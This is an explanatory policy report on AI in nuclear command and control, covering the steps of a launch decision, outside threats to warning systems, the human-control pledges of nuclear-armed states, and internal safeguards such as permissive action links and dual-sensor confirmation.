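# How states manage military AI and nuclear risk without binding agreements

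## What are the risks, and what can stand in for a treaty?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Each of the nine nuclear-armed states runs its own version. Militaries have been automating parts of it since the Cold War. Newer software learns patterns from data. It can summarise intelligence or rank options, but its makers often cannot trace how it does so.

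New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and no binding agreement covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they have not formally renounced one, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China, Russia and the United States are expected to discuss risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Höller rated the chances of actual cuts as low in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi* (2026).

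NC3 systems differ widely between countries. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the United States has more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems, many of them decades old. China's network is simpler and carries less Cold War hardware, so new technology is easier to add. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to the political leadership, which raises concern about a single point of failure. All NC3 systems face the same awkward requirement that the weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. Airborne command posts help meet the first part of this requirement, while electronic locks and the rule that two people must act together help meet the second.

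### Six steps to a launch

The American sequence is the best documented, and most of the detail below comes from *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority.

US warning of a missile attack begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket plume almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Five large radars, from Greenland to California, can pick up an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. Software already does much of this work. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe rule-based programs that identify a launch and its trajectory and pass the result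 to an operator for validation, and a newer NORAD tool, Pathfinder, that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Machine learning could help sort real threats from ordinary activity faster.

In the next step, teams at NORAD and STRATCOM assess the warning and report how confident they are that an attack is real. US practice relies on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, and Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only when two independent sensors agree. But by Knight-Boyle's account, a president under time pressure could order a launch on warning before the ground radars have contributed any data. AI is attractive at this step because it could combine the feeds quickly, tell warheads from decoys and filter out false alarms. However, the two-sensor rule is valuable because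 the sensors fail independently, and a single model that interprets both feeds could introduce the same error into both readings. Such a model would also have very little training data because, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, there have been few nuclear crises.

The third step, preparing options, mostly happens long before any crisis. The president issues guidance, military planners turn it into targets and strike plans, and lawyers review the results. The finished options go into the "black book", which an officer carries near the president at all times. STRATCOM can build a small new option during a crisis, but it would not have time to plan a strike with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to ease that limit by continually generating and re-ranking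 strike options as intelligence arrives. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that a commander under pressure may never think of an option that the algorithm did not list.

The leader then decides. In the United States, the president can make this decision without anyone else's agreement. Advisers join an emergency conference, which becomes a formal decision conference once the president wants to discuss nuclear options. The president can also choose to wait. AI can affect this step through decision support, which is software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for the person deciding. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the danger is false confidence in the information that reaches the leader. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*,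 Shanahan (2025) wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

The fifth step is transmitting the order. The president confirms his identity with a code card, and the Pentagon's command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. Software already helps to compose such messages once a human has decided, and US officers want AI to help orders arrive quickly and securely, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. This looks among the least troubling of the proposed uses, since a human has already made the decision, but a fault could still block an order to stop.

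The last step is the launch. Crews compare the codes in the message with those in a locked safe. Land-based missiles depend on a voting system among five two-officer crews for each squadron of 50 missiles. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. AI could in principle replace these crews, or steer a weapon after launch. Su and colleagues know of no autonomous nuclear system in operation, though they point to Russia's reported work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The idea of automating this step is not new. Saltini and colleagues note that some NC3 components are "fail-deadly", meaning that they treat a loss of communications as evidence of an attack and may trigger an automated response.

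Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Yet participants in workshops that the Federation of American Scientists (2025) reported on agreed that AI was already in parts of it, mainly early warning and signals processing, and Mishra and Reiner trace its use back decades. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AI. The term can cover rule-based programs, which give the same output for the same input and have rules an engineer can inspect, as well as large neural networks, which are much harder to check. Evidence that large neural networks have entered NC3 is thin, and secrecy leaves the question open. Saltini and colleagues call it highly likely that they have, but rely on STRATCOM's stated plans and on partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which don't show that the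 networks are used in warning centres.

### Threats from outside the chain

A state could keep all AI out of its own NC3 and still face nuclear risks from AI, because other states can use AI against the forces and sensors that the six steps depend on.

Conventional strikes are the clearest example of the risk. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones on a large scale, damaging Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers. During the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues, citing a Pakistani institute, report that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

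AI may also make hidden forces easier to find. Submarines and mobile launchers are the weapons most likely to survive a first strike, which is why they make retaliation credible. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States were preparing to test algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. Shanahan argues that if such tracking became reliable, the state being tracked would have less faith in its ability to retaliate and more reason to strike early.

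Cyber operations can steal information from NC3 networks or disrupt them, and a third party could use one to provoke a conflict between two others. Adding AI to NC3 would make it more vulnerable to such operations. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data, among the dangers. Anti-satellite weapons threaten the spacecraft that carry early-warning sensors and secure communications.

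Shared equipment makes these risks worse. Most US NC3 systems support both conventional and nuclear missions, which specialists call entanglement. An attacker may blind a radar to help win a conventional battle, and the defender may mistake this for the start of a nuclear strike. Doctrine can support that reading. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks".

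### Why minutes matter

Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines close to shore could arrive in perhaps half that time. Detecting and assessing an attack and carrying out a launch would use up part of that time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide whether to launch, according to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress's research arm.

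The time pressure comes largely from launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to retaliate after sensors report an attack and before warheads land, so that it can use its missiles and command links before an attacker destroys them. US officials tend to call this "launch under attack". Su and colleagues consider that label misleading because the American missiles would leave before any warhead detonated. The United States says that China may be moving towards the same posture, and a retired Chinese missile officer has put his country's reaction time at "within a few minutes".

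Under such a posture, a state has only minutes to discover an error inside its NC3. An outside attack on a satellite or radar does harm differently, by removing the second source of evidence that a careful leader would want to wait for, in a crisis when waiting already seems dangerous.

The Congressional Research Service reports that defenders of prompt launch consider it less dangerous than critics claim. They say a president would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and can always delay because bombers can take off early and submarines may survive. This is a fair point about the United States now, but the option to wait depends on forces that an enemy cannot find, and AI-aided tracking could make them easier to find. The argument also does little to reassure a country that has seconds rather than minutes to decide.

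AI might also give leaders more time to think by speeding up the assessment of warnings. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that it could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. But if each side's military uses the minutes saved to respond faster, nobody gains time to think. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop sensibly worried less about outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs built for a rapid decision that nobody can check.

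### In the loop and on the loop

Most proposals for restraint depend on the distinction between a human *in* the loop and a human *on* the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take the action unless a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters greatly when there are only minutes to decide, because an on-the-loop system carries on if the person does nothing.

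Officials do not always distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In its 2025 statement to Congress, STRATCOM promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, while the officers in The War Zone's account speak of humans "in or at least on the loop". Su and colleagues find that states have not agreed on definitions or on which actions the principle covers. It plainly covers authorising a launch, but may or may not cover sorting the sensor data on which the authorisation rests.

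### Instruments short of a treaty, and the treaty itself

States have several ways to limit these risks, and they differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone changes their mind.

National doctrine includes declaratory policy, a state's public statements about when and how it would use its weapons. A unilateral commitment goes a little further because the state announces a restraint on itself, without a formal exchange of obligations, as China and India do when they promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Internal safeguards are the devices, rules and reviews inside a state's own forces that prevent accidental, unauthorised or mistaken use. Informal talks are called track 1 when they are between officials, track 1.5 when officials and experts take part together, and track 2 when only experts do. Governments endorse a politically binding text without taking on legal obligations,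 while a binding agreement creates obligations under international law.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can check | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and unilateral commitments | The state that announces them, by its own word | No outsider by right; rivals judge from forces and behaviour | The government rewrites the policy |
| Internal safeguards | Officers, crews and contractors | The state's own inspectors, and its legislature if it has access | An internal order, possibly a secret one |
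| Informal talks | Nobody | There is no obligation to check | One side stops attending |
| Politically binding texts | Endorsing governments, politically but not legally | Other endorsers, from whatever each chooses to disclose | Repudiation or plain neglect |
| Binding agreement | The states that join, under international law | The parties, as far as the text gives them means | Expiry, or withdrawal under its terms |

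It is often unclear when a non-binding commitment has ended. The US-led political declaration on military AI dates from the Biden administration, and the next administration has not rescinded it, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Such a declaration can remain in place even if no one acts on it. New START, a binding treaty, had an end date, so it was clear when its limits lapsed.

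Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and data exchanges, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. They can be legally binding or voluntary. The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea was binding, but it regulated how ships and aircraft behaved near each other and did not cap either side's forces. A 2014 code for unplanned naval encounters in the western Pacific is voluntary, and China, France, Russia and the United States have joined it.

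Rules of conduct like these could matter more for AI than their modest origins suggest. Even a sincere, legally binding promise to keep a human in charge of nuclear launches would not cover a conventional drone flying toward an early-warning radar, but a rule about where such drones may fly would.

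## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI and nuclear weapons?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The Arms Control Association collects their statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* and sees a "broad but loose consensus". It adds that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

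| Document | Date | Operative words | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
| US, UK and French working paper | August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political commitment |
| US Nuclear Posture Review | October 2022 | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | National policy |
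| US AI framework for national security | October 2024 | Agencies may not use AI to "[r]emove a human 'in the loop'" for those actions | Binding on US agencies while in force |
| US defence act, section 1638 | December 2024 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| Russian comment to the UN | December 2024 | Human control is "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI | National position |
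| Pakistani submission to the UN | Reply to a 2024 resolution | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | National position |
| Chinese arms control white paper | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | National policy |
| Indian statement in Geneva | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | National position |
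| Russian report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference | 2026 | Human judgement to "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| French report for the same conference | 2026 | Refers back to the August 2022 commitment | National report |
| US report to the same conference | May 2026 | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for informing and executing decisions | National report |

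Only section 1638 is a law. But a state can also legally bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 in a case over French nuclear tests. In its national report of March 2025, for example, France describes its 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT as legally binding. Nothing in the wordings above suggests that any government intends its promise on human control to be legally binding.

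### The American versions

The idea predates the Biden administration's pledges. In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The administration's 2022 commitment was broader. It promised human involvement in actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision, which includes work done before the president decides anything. The Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, also covers decisions to *terminate* nuclear use. The joint paper with Britain and France does not include the wording on termination.

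In October 2024 the White House turned the pledge into a rule for its own agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) describes a framework released with a presidential memorandum. Agencies had to adopt minimum safety practices for "high impact" uses of AI or seek an annual waiver. No waiver was available for prohibited uses, which included removing the human from the loop for nuclear weapons. This is the most practical of the pledges because an official buying software can apply it. But it was the first version of a document that a National Security Council committee wrote and could revise, and a later president can replace it without anyone's consent.

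In the defence act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), the U.S. Congress set out both an opinion and a policy on AI in nuclear systems. The opinion, formally a "sense of Congress", is that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of warheads, provided that the military takes care not to expose its most critical systems. The policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the way weapons work, the validation of messages from commanders, or the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions".

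The section says only what "should" happen, and contains no ban, penalty or duty to report. Members of Congress can quote it at hearings, but the executive decides whether a particular system complies. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command. That is true only if "first" means the first in a statute. Encode acknowledges that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

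A stricter Senate proposal, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Congress Docket's summary. The prohibition would cover only that step.

The Trump administration has reaffirmed the pledge. In October 2025 it joined Britain in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the United Nations, in which the three governments declined to support a resolution on AI and nuclear weapons but restated their "long-standing" 2022 commitment. In May 2026 it repeated the pledge in its own report to the NPT review conference, with slightly different wording. The 2022 text covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 text drops that phrase and promises a human in the loop "in all cases". The new wording may be weaker, although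 it sounds firmer. The older text applied to each critical action separately, while a government could arguably satisfy the newer one with a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president. The drafters may not have intended a change in meaning, but without agreed definitions, outsiders can judge the pledge only by its wording.

### Britain and France

Britain was the first to make a promise, two months before the joint paper. Its 2022 strategy accepts that AI may enter its "strategic systems" but promises that they will remain under political control. The United Kingdom's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) adds that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use, and that the submarines on patrol are at several days' notice to fire. This notice period makes the promise much easier to keep, because saving a few minutes with AI matters little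 when a leader has days to decide, although Britain could presumably shorten the notice in a crisis.

France is in a similar position. Only the president can order nuclear use, and France twice lowered the readiness of its forces in the 1990s, including by giving them more time to respond. Its report for the 2026 review conference notes the August 2022 commitment but adds no new wording. France has been more concerned about sharing control with allies than with machines. In March 2026 President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which several European countries will work more closely with France's nuclear forces. France (2026) told the conference in May that it will not share planning, execution or the final decision under this policy.

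### Russia and China

Russia's report to the 2026 conference says the decision to use nuclear weapons rests with the president and describes decisive human involvement as "an absolute constant" amid technological change. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the report, treats this passage as new and encouraging. Russia's December 2024 comment to the United Nations was about weapons with AI in general, rather than nuclear weapons specifically.

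The strength of this statement depends partly on the translation. The machine translation that the Arms Control Association uses has "strict oversight" by the highest military and political leadership, while *Messages from Moscow* quotes "strict control". Oversight could describe a human *on* the loop, whereas control comes closer to a human *in* the loop. One translated noun is weak evidence, but the statement is so short that there is little else to interpret.

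China's white paper refers to human beings taking "ultimate responsibility" and keeping "all relevant weapons systems" under control "to prevent unauthorized actions", without singling out nuclear weapons. China endorsed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" separately, in a November 2024 joint statement with the United States.

### India, Pakistan and the two without a pledge

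India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, made its promise in a single clause to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Pakistan notes that some states have committed themselves to meaningful human control, supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" it. In NPT language, that term covers only the five recognised powers and so excludes Pakistan, though Islamabad probably means it more broadly. But Pakistan does not say what it will do with its own forces.

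The Arms Control Association lists no statement from Israel or North Korea. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise how it would control them. North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces is closer to the opposite of a pledge, because it provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" need not mean that a machine launches the strike, since officers could do so under orders prepared in advance, but the wording is unlikely to reassure neighbours about automation.

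### Where the words apply in the chain

The differences between these formulas are easiest to see in a hypothetical state that has automated as much of its nuclear command as it can. One model combines satellite and radar data and rates an attack as almost certain. Another ranks the strike options. With six minutes left to decide, the leader approves the top-ranked option. Software then writes and sends the order, and the launchers fire without crews.

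A promise of human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons permits all of this, because a person made the decision. Section 1638 also allows the first half, the automated judgment that an attack is real, and Congress even recommends AI for early warning and planning. The second half, the automated launch, would conflict with Section 1638 because the president's decision would launch the missiles without any further "positive human actions". The American, British and French formula of 2022 rules out both halves, because nobody took part in executing the order or in judging whether the attack was real, which is surely critical to informing the decision.

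The table below applies the same reading to each wording. "Unclear" means that a government could argue it either way in good faith.

| Wording | Warning | Assessment | Options | Decision | Transmission | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Informing and executing" (US, UK, France, 2022) | If "critical" | Yes | If "critical" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1638 (US, 2024) | No | No | No | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
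| "Human political control" (UK, 2022) | No | No | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| "The decision to use" (US and China, 2024) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Relevant weapons systems" (China, 2025) | No | No | No | Implied | Probably | Yes |
| "Decisive role" (Russia, 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (India, 2026) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
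| "Meaningful human control" of decisions (Pakistan) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

Some of these entries depend on how the wording is read. Pakistan's covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but "meaningful" might require more than a leader's approval, since a leader who approves whatever the software puts first, with no way to question it, arguably has no meaningful control. India's "decisions", in the plural, could include decisions about alert levels or targets. Russia's phrase covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons", so in principle it applies to every step, but it commits Russia to nothing definite except at the president's step. It would be compatible with Perimetr, the Soviet-built system for retaliating after the leadership is dead, as long as people play the decisive part in activating it.

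The 2022 formula is clearly the most demanding, but it is hard to apply to the first step, detecting a launch. Satellites and software already detect and identify launches without anyone's authorisation. If a human must be in the loop for everything that informs the president, the United States was already in breach of the promise when it made it. The drafters must have meant something narrower that they didn't write down, perhaps that an operator has to validate the result before it goes any further, as American operators do now. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't help, because it is about a person selecting and authorising targets for a weapon to engage, and warning software doesn't engage targets.

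So the promise is vaguest about the steps where militaries most want to use AI, and there is also less political agreement about those steps. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, writes in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the dangers of reducing human involvement in launch decisions and execution probably outweigh the benefits. But Peters also wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. If such an analysis reached the president in a crisis, it would inform a nuclear decision, and the Pentagon would determine whether it was "critical" to that decision.

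### Why Russia objects to "meaningful"

In its 2024 comment, Russia opposes using Pakistan's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", in international agreements. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous conventional weapons. Russia also opposes using "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement" and the more technical terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It says that international law does not clearly define these phrases and terms.

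Su and colleagues also find a lack of shared definitions. When an agreement leaves a term undefined, each side can more easily accuse the other of breaking it, so a state that expects such accusations from hostile governments has some reason to be wary.

Russia's objection that international law doesn't define these terms applies equally to "decisive role", a phrase Russia itself used in 2026. States usually deal with an undefined term by negotiating a definition, but Russia, in the Arms Control Association's account, has generally preferred to regulate military AI on its own. The terms it objects to include explainability and reliability, which are properties of software that an engineer can test for, at least roughly. An agreement that required them would constrain the design of warning and planning tools. Russia does accept that a human being bears responsibility for the decision to use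 force, but that principle only settles whom to blame after a disaster and allows any design beforehand. China's "ultimate responsibility" has the same weakness.

### Threatening nuclear use to protect nuclear command

All of these promises concern a state's own nuclear chain of command. By contrast, states have used doctrine to threaten nuclear retaliation for outside attacks on that chain.

The American version of this threat is the most explicit. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on US or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might draw a nuclear response. As worded, this could include a cyber operation. The Biden administration's 2022 review stated a "goal of moving toward a sole purpose declaration", which would say that nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Such a declaration would have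 been hard to reconcile with the 2018 threat.

The 2018 passage probably still stands, though the evidence is thin. *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that he planned no formal review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term "was very good". That appears to restore the threat, but it is one official's remark at a hearing. Two days later, Colby told a House committee that the Pentagon was "thinking about a nuclear strategy" that he could not discuss in open session.

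Russia revised its nuclear doctrine by presidential decree in November 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation* describes how the revision widened the range of situations that might lead to nuclear use. The doctrine keeps a condition from the 2020 version, which covers enemy action against state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. It adds a condition that covers reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross Russia's border. Both conditions are still in force, and Russia's 2026 report to the NPT conference draws on the same document.

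France is deliberately less specific. Its 2025 report describes nuclear weapons as protection against any threat from a state to France's vital interests, "whatever form" the threat takes. The report explains that France will not spell out the conditions for using them because an aggressor could then calculate the risks. France could surely choose to treat an attack on its nuclear command as such a threat. The report still lists the 2017 strategic review, which France updated in 2021, among the sources of this doctrine. Macron's 2026 speech expanded the role of French weapons in defending Europe, so he probably did not mean to narrow the kinds of threat they deter.

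Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT that keep their obligations. It reserves the right to reconsider that promise if emerging technologies come to have an impact comparable to chemical or biological weapons.

There is a decent argument for threatening nuclear retaliation for attacks on early-warning satellites. Every nuclear power benefits if its rivals are afraid to attack its satellites, because a leader who can still detect missile launches has less reason to panic. But if the threat fails, the state would have to consider nuclear use just after losing some of its sensors. Keeping a human in the loop doesn't help much, because the human would be missing the same data.

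Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars and strategic bombers came close to the kind of attack that Russia's doctrine says could justify a nuclear response, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Moscow evidently reads the doctrine as allowing a nuclear response, not requiring one. Russia's restraint is reassuring, but it also means that the nuclear threat did not protect the radars.

### What doctrine is good for, and how long it lasts

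The advantage of doctrine is that a state can set it without anyone else's agreement. Russia rejects most of the vocabulary that others would want in a joint text, yet it could still include a sentence about human judgement in its own report. India stated its position in a single speech. A treaty would have required both governments to agree on definitions that remain unsettled after years of talks about autonomous weapons.

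Doctrine also instructs a state's own forces. The 2022 US review informed the Pentagon's 2024 update of its nuclear employment guidance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Officers who plan strikes or write software requirements therefore have a reason to care what the public review says, even if no foreign government can enforce it. France also claims in its 2025 report that repeating the same principles in public provides the predictability on which stability and trust depend.

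France's record since then shows the limits of that. The March 2025 report gives the arsenal as fewer than 300 warheads and describes this as the lowest level that the strategic situation permits. A year later Macron announced an increase in a speech, as Ifri (2026), a French research institute, reports, and France stopped publishing even a ceiling. In the same speech, he replaced the old threat of "unacceptable" damage with a threat of damage from which an adversary "would not recover". A speaker at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, assured members that this left the substance of the doctrine unchanged. That may be true, but a rival's analysts have to guess whether it is.

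American policy can change with even less publicity. The United States told the 2026 conference that it routinely publishes its nuclear policies. At about the same time, the Pentagon was conducting what Creedon, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's nuclear review*, describe as a "close hold mini review", too small to be a formal posture review but with significant implications. Several of them had recommended such a review, so the description is not hostile. By August, Colby reportedly wanted to give less weight to "damage limitation", the long-standing requirement to be able to destroy much of an enemy's nuclear force. Published policy has also changed. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* that the 2026 National Defense Strategy emphasises "escalation management", a term the 2018 review did not use.

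The human-in-the-loop pledge survived the change from Biden to Trump. The new administration repeated it twice, even though it could have let the pledge lapse by not mentioning it. The pledge had appeared in the 2022 nuclear review, and the new administration preferred the 2018 one. It also disliked much of Biden's AI policy, and the Republican platform had promised to revoke his main executive order on AI.

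This is limited evidence that the pledge is more than one president's preference. The 2022 review also contained the goal of moving toward a sole purpose declaration, and that goal did not survive. Both statements had the same author, the same legal status and the same opponents in office after January 2025. The obvious difference is that a sole purpose declaration would have given up a threat the new administration wanted to keep, while there is no sign that anyone in the Pentagon wanted to take the president or the launch crews out of the chain.

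The pledge has so far survived a change of government, but no government has yet had a reason to break it. If the Pentagon wanted a warning system that raised the alarm without waiting for an operator, the administration would have to withdraw the "informing" half of the pledge or decide, possibly without telling anyone, that the operator's check was not "critical".

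## What internal controls stand behind the promises?

In practice, the people who run the system decide whether an operator's check on a warning counts as "critical", and they do so through internal safeguards. Cold War engineers designed the oldest of these to guard against stolen weapons, rogue officers and forged orders, and as far as anyone knows they have worked. A confident but wrong assessment that an attack is under way is harder to guard against, because everyone who acts on it is obeying a genuine order.

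### Locks, pairs and codes

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that the human chain of command between a leader and the launchers is also supposed to stop any order that isn't genuine. The older safeguards make it hard to get a fake order through that chain.

A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm until someone enters the right code, and later models disable themselves after a few wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the first links in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops or a single officer with a grievance might otherwise have used a weapon without authorization. The lock protects against theft and against a crew acting on its own, but not against a misleading AI assessment, because a president who believes the assessment will release the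 codes.

Locks also slow a launch, and some commanders have resented that. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried that a real code would delay a wartime launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. Whoever is right, outsiders could not tell at the time whether the safeguard was working.

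The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or the means of launching one. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an American missile command post, the two officers turn their keys together, at consoles too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards well against one person's malice or mistake, though it doesn't cover the president's own decision. It is weaker than it looks against a misleading assessment. A second officer is a good check if he or she has separate grounds for judgement, but adds little if both officers are reading the same AI model's output.

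Authentication codes protect against forged or garbled orders, and AI has made this old precaution more useful. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of a leader during a crisis. A convincing fake of the president's voice would still lack the codes. But the codes don't protect against a fake of a rival leader announcing an attack, which might reach the president as intelligence and persuade him to send a genuine order.

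### Two kinds of sensor

Of these old safeguards, only confirmation by two different kinds of sensor deals with false assessments, and it has done so in practice. On 9 November 1979 a live American warning computer ran a training tape by mistake, and the displays showed a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. A faulty computer chip produced similar false displays in June 1980, and the same kind of check exposed the error.

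*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so somebody had to look beyond the data. This argument is persuasive for a model that gets its input from the computer with the tape in it. But a model with its own lines to the radars and satellites would probably have found no sign of an attack, just as the officers did when they called. Where engineers connect the model to the system therefore matters a great deal, perhaps more than how capable it is.

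A military can preserve this check fairly cheaply by letting operators see each sensor's readings before any model combines them. It could also lose the check without noticing if a commander bought an AI tool to merge the feeds and then retired the old displays to save money. A human would still be in the loop, so the government could say it had kept its pledge.

### Failsafe reviews and a checklist

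In a failsafe review, a state looks for ways its own weapons could be involved in an accident, a mistaken launch or sabotage. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and did not need Moscow's agreement to hold it or to act on it. The review led the Navy to add a lock to its Trident submarines, whose crews could until then have launched without a code from outside. A crew now needs a key from a safe on board, and the launch order contains the safe's combination.

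Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2022 to order another review, covering nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack. Its detailed findings do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot easily find out whether the reviewers looked at machine learning in the warning centres or whether the Pentagon acted on their advice. Members of Congress with access to classified reports may know more.

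The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, also recommends regular failsafe reviews in *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*. It proposes the framework as a tool any nuclear-armed state could use to examine its own NC3. The risks listed range from malfunction and cyber-attack to poor training and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. For each risk, the framework recommends guardrails, each with open-ended questions for officials to ask themselves.

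Some of the guardrails would make a real difference, such as using new technology in NC3 only for applications where the military has tested it thoroughly. Another is to run alternative systems in parallel and keep manual procedures as a fallback, which is roughly what worked in the 1979 false alarm. The network also wants states to pledge publicly that they will keep AI out of NC3 unless it is "reliable, transparent, and trustworthy". A state that took "transparent" literally would have to exclude most large neural networks. Perhaps the best of the questions is whether a military has measurable indicators of overreliance on automated output, such as changes in how its operators behave. Without them, it has little evidence that keeping a human in the loop helps.

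The checklist has no scoring, and governments need not share their answers. That is part of its appeal, since a Pakistani or Russian officer could work through it without admitting a weakness to anyone. But many of the questions begin with "how comprehensively" or "how effectively", and a ministry that wants to protect a programme will be tempted to answer too favourably.

### Testing software that nobody can read

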